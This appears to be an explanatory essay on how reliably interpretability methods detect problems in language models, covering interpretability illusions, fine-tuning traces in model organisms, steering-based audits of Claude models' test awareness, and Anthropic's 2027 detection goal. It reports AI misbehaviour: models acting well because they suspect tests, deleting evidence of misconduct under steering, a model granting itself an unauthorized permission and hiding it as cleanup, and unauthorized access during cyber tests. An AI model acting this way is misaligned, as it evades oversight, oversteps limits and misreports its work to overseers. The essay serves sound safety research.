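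Other ways of dividing up a model may be less arbitrary. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits a model's weights into components instead of its activations into features. When researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. However, the largest model they tried had only about 67 million parameters, and this result doesn't show whether the components stay the same across random seeds.

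### Interpretability illusions

Researchers call a finding an interpretability illusion when it looks convincing but misdescribes the model. The most familiar kind comes from looking only at the texts that activate a unit most strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons seemed about as easy to understand as transcoder features on such texts, but did noticeably worse when texts were sampled from the full range of activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculates its scores on randomly chosen pieces of text to check that descriptions hold beyond the strongest examples.

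A high detection score can mislead in a similar way. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect. But the text that activated the chosen neurons most showed that they were almost never responding to the phrases, so they could separate the test examples without representing the phrases. The chosen transcoder features were responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

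Interventions can create illusions too. Some methods search for a direction in a model's activations and test it by swapping that part of the activation between two inputs, which researchers call patching a subspace. If the answer changes to match the other input, the direction seems to hold the relevant information. A tiny invented network shows how this can go wrong. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and it computes three internal numbers:

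a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 2b + c

The output does not depend on a, and b is dormant because it is 0 for every input, so the output comes entirely from c. When x is 1, the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x is −1, they are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.

Suppose a search picks the direction halfway between a and b. A researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the part of the activation along that direction with the same part from x = −1. This subtracts 1 from both a and b, which gives (0, −1, 1), so the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. That is exactly the network's output for x = −1, and the reverse swap works just as well. But the swap leaves c unchanged. It changes the output by using a difference in a, which doesn't affect the output, to change b, a pathway the network never otherwise uses.

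The researcher could discover this by swapping a and b separately, since neither swap would change the output. They could also check whether b ever differs from 0 on ordinary inputs.

It is less clear how much this matters in real models. Potts says that Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that distributed alignment search, a popular search method, can find illusory structure. He and his colleagues, who use the method, replied that the structure is real. He still thinks so, at least mathematically, but concedes that a pathway no input can activate may not be relevant. "Illusion" seems a fair word if the goal is to explain how the model normally works, but the pathway is still usable by someone who only wants to control the model.

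### What should count as understanding?

"Understanding" can mean at least four things, and each has its own measures and its own way of failing:

| Sense of understanding | Measures that come closest | How a method can do well and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior on new inputs | Forecasts of a model's answers or mistakes | Word counts helped predict when Qwen would stop reasoning, without showing why |
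| Controlling behavior by intervention | Steering, fact editing, ablation tests | A swap can work through a dormant pathway |
| Compression into a short account | Circuit size, number of active features, ARC's surprise accounting | Some of Drori's small circuits did not match the full model |
| Human comprehension | Automated interpretability scores, as a substitute | Single-token features in random models are easy to describe |

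Reconstruction error is best understood as a measure of compression. When the number of active features is limited, it measures how well a short list of numbers can approximate an activation. But the list compresses the activation, not the computation that produced it, and the dictionary of features may contain millions of entries.

Automated scores are a poor substitute for human comprehension because another language model reads the explanations. Potts notes that even if a second model could perfectly recreate a feature's activity from a description, this would only show that the description was enough to identify the pattern. A direct test would be to give people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, and compare their predictions with those of people who had not seen the explanation. Researchers rarely do this, probably because it is slow and expensive.

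Any of these abilities can exist without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles without knowing what caused them, and doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The best evidence of understanding would combine all four. A person would read a short account of a model and correctly predict what an untried intervention will do on an unfamiliar input. Prediction on unfamiliar inputs probably matters most for safety, since a model may become dangerous in situations nobody has tested.

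### Every science has bad instruments

Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other part of AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training. Those researchers didn't declare a crisis over reports that some supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and they kept making progress. He also points out that his team built AxBench in a few months with little money, so a company like Anthropic could afford to produce a new version every week.

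Early thermometers are a good precedent. Alcohol and mercury thermometers gave different readings, and scientists improved them by comparing them long before they had a good theory of heat. If scientists had waited for a perfect thermometer, they might never have developed the theory.

This is a good reason to keep measuring, provided that people stop relying on measures that have failed. Interpretability researchers have a mixed record on this. They have designed controls that exposed real weaknesses and have built better tests. But Anthropic tried random weights in 2023, and three years later Korznikov and colleagues still had to propose random baselines as a standard check. Recent papers also still report loss recovered relative to a zeroed layer, although OpenAI showed in 2024 how much that baseline can inflate scores.

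### Controls for any reported score

Four controls would make scores much harder to misread. The first is a random baseline. Running the method on a random model tests whether the score depends on anything the model learned, and randomizing the dictionary tests whether it depends on anything the dictionary learned. Neither has to take much compute for small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

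Researchers should also report a score on held-out data of a different kind from the data they used to find the explanation. Potts considers this the best protection against spurious results, because in his experience the structure that methods find in random networks doesn't carry over to new cases. This check can matter for dictionaries too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds a persistent gap between their scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. But researchers can't run the check if they fit an explanation to every relevant example, because they have no new cases left to test it on.

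A report should also name the most plausible rival explanation and an experiment that would tell the two apart. With the two switches, the researcher could remove P and Q, the ones they found, and see whether the network still works. Repeating the search from several random starts is an easy way to find rivals, provided the researchers publish all the explanations that scored well.

Finally, researchers should write down their prediction before they run the test, along with what they will conclude if it fails. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* does this for its random dictionary control. The paper would keep its title if the trained dictionary significantly outperformed the random one in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary was within noise of the trained one in at least 8, the paper would instead describe its contribution as a way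 of weighting rare features. The authors added this control after seeing their main results, but they set the rule before running it.

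## Do results on planted problems carry over to real ones?

Even a well-controlled test on a planted problem shows only that a method can find planted problems. Researchers usually plant a problem by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on material about a single subject. A real problem is more likely to develop by accident, during long training on varied material. If narrow training leaves traces in the model that varied training doesn't, a method could do well on planted problems by detecting those traces and then fail on real ones.

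### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

These marks can be very easy to read, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, but none of the fine-tuning data:

1. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for the first five tokens.
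2. They average the differences at each position, which gives five vectors.
3. They turn each vector into words, for instance by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word.
4. They also add a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests.

One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers. The words from its vectors included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When one of the vectors was added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a reply about "cozy cat coffee".

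The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes. An investigator based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify only the broad subject to get a 2.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
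| Activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues treat this result mainly as a warning about the models rather than as a success for reading internals. Training a model for general chat left little or no readable trace, and training on a moderately broad domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did. The trace of narrow training also dominated that of chat training. The investigator did about as well when the team compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, even though the differences then included everything the models had learned from both chat and narrow training.

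The likely cause is overfitting. Every fine-tuning document concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by favoring that subject in all text. To test this, the team reset the fine-tuned model's activations to their original values along the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted them. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

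Mixing in other data removes most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With 40,000 web texts, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, but one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior, but they can't rule out that other artifacts remain.

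These results may help explain a pattern in AuditBench. Comparing weights before and after training helped with models trained on documents, but hardly at all with models trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Realistic problems and worst cases

*Three types of model organism* separates model organisms meant to behave like real cases from worst cases, which needn't be realistic but are meant to be at least as hard as anything real. A model with an obvious trace serves neither purpose, because it is both unlike a real case and easier. Failures on such models are more informative than successes, because a tool that can't find an obvious problem probably won't find a subtle one.

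Researchers can also build model organisms with properties they expect in future models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks these will usually be better test cases than problems in current models. Future systems will be expensive to evaluate, will know more about their situation and may scheme against their developers. Researchers can train some of these properties into a model now. If they wait for the properties to appear naturally, they could have little time left to develop a method.

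Someone who appears to be on the DeepMind team replied that model organisms suit narrow tests, but that freely exploring one probably doesn't teach people much that generalizes. The commenter conceded this but still thought that researchers developing methods should focus on model organisms for now.

That is a sensible division of labor, but fine-tuning traces are a problem even for narrow tests. A model organism can behave exactly as intended and still have unrealistic internals. Researchers could check whether a tool relies on these traces by training several versions of the model with different amounts of unrelated data. If the tool stops working on some versions while the planted behavior stays just as strong, it was probably detecting the traces.

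### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented use of internals on a production model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% of cases it said that the scenario seemed to be a test. Anthropic therefore knew from the model's answers that it often suspected a test, but not how much of its good behavior depended on that suspicion.

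The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. On the honeypot prompts, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among those whose activity increased most. On documents like those used in pretraining, features hardly changed. This fits the view that varied training leaves few traces on unrelated text, although the method differs from Minder and colleagues'.

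The researchers then tried to suppress the awareness, using 14 vectors. Ten were dictionary features, including the ones that had increased. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario":

v = activation on the first prompt − activation on the second

h′ = h − αv

Both activations come from the prompt's last token. The researchers subtracted the vector, multiplied by a strength α, from the activation h at every token. They chose α by hand, looking for large effects that didn't make the answers incoherent.

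| Test | Remarked on being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The often-quoted 8% is thus the highest result among 14 vectors on one set of prompts. Most of the other vectors gave between 0% and 5%. The figure is also rough, since treating the 100 prompts as a random sample gives a range of about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering, and in over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. It seems fair to conclude, as Anthropic does, that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved. The 8% doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in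 ordinary use, where such scenarios are presumably much rarer.

### Did the vector itself cause the misbehavior?

Steering could raise the rate of misbehavior without revealing any hidden tendency, for example if any strong steering makes a model behave badly. The researchers tested this with ten randomly chosen dictionary features, set to the same size as the others. The random features reduced remarks about testing less than the others did, and they produced no misaligned actions.

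This control doesn't rule out a vector that mixes two concepts. Suppose a vector is half "this is a test" and half "behave ethically". Subtracting it would remove some of the model's ethics along with its awareness of being tested, so the model would misbehave even if that awareness had never affected its behavior. Anthropic can't exclude this but thinks it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad behavior. The control is also weaker for the prompt-pair vectors, which weren't set to a standard size. Vectors of matching size from unrelated pairs of prompts would have been a better comparison.

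Damaged reasoning is another possible explanation. In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed it had leaked a company's techniques. Normally it refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. With a testing vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. Perhaps unspoken awareness of being tested had held it back, or perhaps the steering had made it less thoughtful.

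The researchers also looked for the effect without steering. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot prompt from the earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which answers were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's normal behavior, but they explain little of it.

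### Why would a simple vector beat a dictionary?

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best method in this audit was a vector from a single pair of prompts. As in AxBench, the researchers knew the concept in advance, so they could write prompts that differed only in that respect. Several of the dictionary features were for concepts related to testing, such as fantasy, dreams and machine-generated text, rather than testing itself.

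However, Anthropic didn't design the audit to compare simple vectors with dictionary features. It scaled them differently and didn't rank them in the system card's discussion. In a second experiment, where an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behavior. One came from the fictional and real prompts, and the other was the dictionary feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic had also used dictionary features to find what changed during training, which it couldn't have done with a pair of prompts unless someone already suspected the answer. So the audit supports using simple vectors for steering, but it is weak evidence that dictionaries add nothing.

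### Audits since Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic repeated the steering test on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that, as before, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it mention testing less often, but this had little effect on misaligned behavior. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its own honeypots, which may explain the difference. Examining the model's internals revealed no new problem here and mostly supported the behavioral test results.

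The null result is hard to interpret because steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Hua would have been more confident if the model had stopped mentioning testing entirely. Someone replied that steering could also stop these remarks by making the model less willing to mention its awareness, which could still influence it. Hua thinks that steering with a vector derived from contrasting prompts probably reduces stated and unstated awareness together.

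This audit also links planted problems to real ones, which is rare. Hua and his colleagues had trained models to behave differently in tests and in real use, then steered them into showing their real-use behavior during tests. Anthropic used some of their prompts on Opus 4.5. The technique carried over in practice, but we can't tell whether its success rate did, because nobody knows what there was to find in Opus 4.5.

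In July 2026, Anthropic published a new way of reading activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation makes a model likely to say, now or later in the text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it captures the activation's typical effect. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens.

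On Sonnet 4.5, the list sometimes included "fake" and "fictional" during alignment tests, and removing these representations exposed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. This agrees with the earlier audit, but the new tool only confirmed a known problem. The lens also picked up signs of manipulation and panic that weren't explicit in the answers, though in scenarios that researchers had written to provoke bad behavior.

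The same study includes two models with planted problems. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one that had learned to please flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers knew about both problems beforehand, so these are successful checks of the lens, not discoveries. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that one misaligned model showed a sign of deceptive intent as it began to answer a prompt that gave no hint of it. It also includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda on an open model. In its basic form, the lens can name only concepts that fit into one token.

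Internal checks are now a regular part of Anthropic's audits. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also contains white-box analyses, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card.

### The missing denominator

Even a long list of such cases wouldn't show how reliable the methods are:

detection rate = problems found / (problems found + problems missed)

Researchers know how many problems they planted in a model, so they can calculate what fraction an audit finds. They can't do this for a production model, because nobody can count the problems that everyone missed. If audits of ten production models found six problems, those might be all that existed or six out of sixty. More audits would add to the number found without showing what fraction that is.

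A clean result is just as hard to score. The Opus 4.5 test might have correctly found that little was wrong, or it might have missed something. Published cases are also a selected sample, because an audit that found something is more interesting to report than one that found nothing. When the model's answers had already pointed to the problem, as with Sonnet 4.5, we learn little about whether examining its internals alone would have revealed it.

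### Ways to score an audit later

To make their results easier to check, auditors could write down, before a model's release, each problem they expect, the situations in which it should appear and how confident they are. They would then deposit the report with an outside party so that it can't be changed. A second team without access to the model's internals would do the same. After a year, independent judges would compare both reports with the problems that users and researchers had found in the meantime.

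Suppose ten problems emerge, and the auditors with access to internals had predicted four of them, while those without had predicted three. The first group's 40% still isn't a true detection rate, because some problems may stay hidden for longer than a year. But the auditors didn't choose which problems would emerge, so they couldn't count only their successes. The judges would have to reject vague predictions, such as "may sometimes mislead users". The developer might fix a predicted problem before release, so it would also need to keep an unchanged copy of the audited model in which the problem could still be observed.

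A different design borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Two teams audit the same model independently, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both missed:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If two teams search the same model separately, and one finds 10 problems, the other finds 12, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20 (10 × 12 / 6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The calculation assumes that the problems one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low. It could be far too low if some of the model's problems are hidden from every team.

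Developers could also turn real problems into blind tests. Once a problem is known, they would give new auditors snapshots of the model from before and after the problem developed, without saying which is which or what to look for. The growth of test awareness between snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 would have been a good candidate. Such a test has a known answer and a problem that nobody planted, and the earlier snapshot gives some idea of the false-alarm rate. It works only with auditors who haven't heard of the problem, which could soon exclude AI investigators whose training data mentions it.

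## The goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Few targets in the field have a date, but progress toward this one is hard to measure because nobody can count the problems in real models.

In the same essay, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He calls this an "MRI for AI". This prediction could come true even if Anthropic misses its 2027 goal. He presumably saw that goal as a stretch, since he expected the full diagnostic tool in the 2030s.

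### What the wording leaves open

"Model problems" could cover a lot. The "brain scan" Amodei hopes for would identify tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The last item includes ordinary mistakes. If every kind of arithmetic error counts as a problem, an audit could find most problems and still miss a plan to deceive. Counting only serious problems avoids this, but requires deciding which problems are serious before the audit starts.

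The goal needs separate numbers for "most" and "reliably", because an average success rate doesn't show how many problems are detected reliably. Suppose auditors examine ten models, each with a different problem, ten times each, and succeed in 60 of the 100 audits. They might have found six of the problems every time and the other four never, in which case they reliably detect most problems. Or they might have found every problem six times out of ten, and so don't reliably detect any.

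It is also unclear how much interpretability may rely on other methods. Amodei's example of progress was the 2025 auditing game, where the teams combined several methods. If such combinations count, a test of the goal also has to measure how much access to the model's internals improves detection.

Finally, "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The two readings are twelve months apart, and Amodei announced the goal only 20 months before the earlier date.

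### How many problems would a test need?

Suppose an audit finds 11 of 14 planted behaviors. (The result is invented.) The detection rate is 79%, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. One standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 11/14 and n = 14, the interval runs from about 52% to 92%. This is good evidence that the audit finds more than half of such problems, but 14 cases are too few to tell whether it finds slightly more than half or nine out of ten.

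Higher rates take many more cases to establish. A method with a true detection rate of 95% would find 59 independent problems in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So showing a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 problems, even if the method misses none.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Independent problems needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
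| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the requirement for 95% from 59 problems to 93.

AuditBench might seem close to this size, but its 56 models are four versions each of 14 behaviors, and some behaviors are easier to find than others however Sheshadri and colleagues planted them. If the four versions of a behavior always gave the same result, testing all 56 models would provide no more information than testing 14. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

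effective number = 56 / (1 + 3r)

where r is the correlation between results on two versions of the same behavior. If r is 0.5, the 56 models are worth about 22 independent cases. A detection rate of 79% would then have an interval of roughly 58% to 91%, compared with 66% to 87% if all 56 were independent. Running the investigator 16 times on each model measures its consistency on that model more precisely, but doesn't add any new problems.

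The team also used 6 of the 14 behaviors while developing its tools. The other 8 were new, but finding all of them would only show a detection rate of at least 69%. To test a claim of 95%, a benchmark would need several times as many different behaviors, preferably in models from several developers.

False alarms can also outnumber correct reports within a single model. Suppose a scan checks a new model for 200 possible problems, and the model has 4 of them. If the scan detects 95% of the problems that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that aren't, it will produce about 4 correct reports and 10 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 2 false reports. But the table also applies to false alarms, so showing a rate of 1% or less would take 299 independent checks for absent problems with no false alarms.

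### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists safety goals with target dates. It doesn't mention the 2027 goal or define its terms, but it did include a more modest goal for interpretability. In February 2026, the company planned to use interpretability in its alignment assessments by October 1, 2026, in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

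A single important finding that behavioral tests had missed might satisfy this. Even so, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would achieve the interpretability parts of the goal, and high confidence for the rest. It warned that using interpretability on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. The 2027 goal has the same difficulty, since a scan that finishes after release can't inform the release decision.

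On October 19, 2026, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic has kept a commitment to update the public document that describes how Claude should behave. It has not otherwise replaced the goal and is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

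Another goal on the roadmap had a clearer test. Anthropic wanted an automated system that found jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its bug bounties. It compared the two on 24 combinations of a forbidden question and a safety filter, and the automated system won on 23 and tied on the other. Anthropic marked that goal as completed and the alignment goal as retired. It could score the jailbreak goal against human results, but it had no similar comparison for the "meaningful signal" in the alignment goal.

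Outsiders have had little chance to measure how well the assessments work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued, partly on the basis of its alignment assessment, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is "very unlikely" in its models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could judge the argument but not rerun the audits. Anthropic has since committed to giving embedded outside evaluators deeper access, which could eventually allow them to judge independently how well the assessments work.

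The interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less misalignment.

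The new priorities are closer to detecting problems than the old ones were. But 18 months from December 2026 is mid-2028, so some of the research might not produce useful results until after the deadline, even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

### What have internals revealed?

Some findings from 2026 are of the kind needed to meet the goal. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked the findings with other methods. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one scenario, in which the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. The translation of its activations into words included "safety evaluation context".

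In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected such awareness more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model almost never stated it. Anthropic now says its interpretability team aims to identify problems that are "hard to see from the outside", and this is a good example. As with Sonnet 4.5, such awareness makes good test results less reassuring, though it isn't misconduct.

Examining Claude Mythos Preview's internals helped explain its bad behavior. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a description of the activations for this step included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone reading the code could have seen the extra permission,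 but the internals were more useful for judging whether the cleanup was innocent.

Anthropic also disclosed more serious incidents that year. In July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests, which deliberately gave it internet access. All the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities.

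The documented use of internals in these incidents is to investigate them after someone knows that something has gone wrong. Lindsey says his team has invested heavily in this work, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Break-ins can also leave traces in logs and on the affected computers, which people can find without reading activations. The incidents would count as successes for detection only if people had first noticed them through internals, and Lindsey's description doesn't establish that.

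Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so in one sense it had already detected the problems, but that was not enough to prevent the incidents. A useful definition of detection would probably require auditors to predict the situations where a tendency becomes dangerous.

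Outside judges could score such predictions against incident reports. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 9, 2026, with examples of unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

Soon after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. It argues against a view he once held, that only interpretability can show whether an AI is safe, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

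Nanda accepts that behavior is an unreliable guide, but thinks this argument holds behavioral methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Superposition and errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models don't try to hide anything. He also finds it generally implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If the same standard applied to detection, demonstrating it would require detecting almost 3,000 independent problems without a miss.

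His alternative is a portfolio of imperfect methods, in which interpretability is valuable because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioral tests miss 30% of problems and interpretability misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 12% of problems escape both. If interpretability misses everything that behavioral tests miss, adding it doesn't help. A target for interpretability should therefore cover how much its misses overlap with those of other methods, as well as its detection rate.

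Nanda is less sure about research by large numbers of very capable AI systems, which might produce breakthroughs he can't foresee. His argument against near-certain detection is convincing, but detecting most problems is a less demanding goal. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said it would be incredibly helpful to find deceptive AI "mediumly reliably".

Wiblin's own rough target was to understand 90% of the concepts 90% of the time, but he also worried during the conversation that deception could be in the 10% that nobody understands. A target based on the share of concepts gives missing an intention to deceive the same weight as missing a reference to baseball.

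A claim from October 2026 has the same limitation. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. He thinks researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this important work but warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier one of 1.7%, and doesn't mean that interpretability will soon be solved. If the estimate holds up, problems could be much easier to trace, but the share of them that an auditor finds could still be higher or lower than the share of neurons the auditor can read.

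### What governments could ask for

Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three proposals to the US government:

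- fund basic interpretability research and make it a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research
- sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organizations to look for weaknesses in high-stakes systems and study them
- prefer more interpretable systems when agencies buy AI for high-stakes uses

None of these has a target score or a deadline. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites Amodei's estimate of five to ten years, not the 2027 goal. Some of the funding methods it suggests, such as prizes and advance commitments to buy a product, would still need a precise test to determine when to pay. The purchasing preference would need a way to rank systems. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop standard metrics, but concedes that this may be premature.

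### Three readings of the goal

Whether Anthropic is close to its goal depends mainly on the reading. These three are specific enough to test:

| Reading | Evidence that would meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability finds serious problems before release that other methods miss | Two teams with equal budgets audit the same new models, one with internals and one without, and the first repeatedly finds confirmed problems that the second misses | Partly met: there are good examples, but no such comparison |
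| An audit with internals reliably detects most planted problems | At least 20 of 30 different problems found in all of 14 repeated audits each, few false alarms on clean models, and a clear gain over the same audit without internals | Not met by the published tests described here |
| Interpretability reliably detects most serious problems in new frontier models | Predictions recorded before release and scored against the problems that emerge, over many models | Not shown, and hard to show by the end of 2027 |

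The first reading resembles the roadmap goal that Anthropic retired. The findings on Opus 4.6 support this reading, and a controlled comparison could settle the question during 2027.

The numbers for the second reading come from the arithmetic above. Finding 20 of 30 problems is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the method finds more than half, and 14 audits without a miss show that it finds a particular problem at least 80% of the time. The test would take 420 audits of models with planted problems, plus audits of clean models and a comparison that doesn't use internals. This is practical, since AuditBench ran 896 audits for each tool configuration. But the best tools in AuditBench didn't read activations, and those that did helped only on the easiest group of models. Meeting the goal on this reading by January 1, 2027, is very unlikely, but it is possible by the end of that year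 if the tools and the agents that use them improve quickly.

The third reading is closest to what Amodei wrote, but too few serious problems may come to light in a year to estimate the detection rate precisely. If ten problems were confirmed and all had been predicted in advance, that would only show a detection rate of at least 74%. This reading is also hard to distinguish from the "MRI for AI" that Amodei expects between 2030 and 2035.
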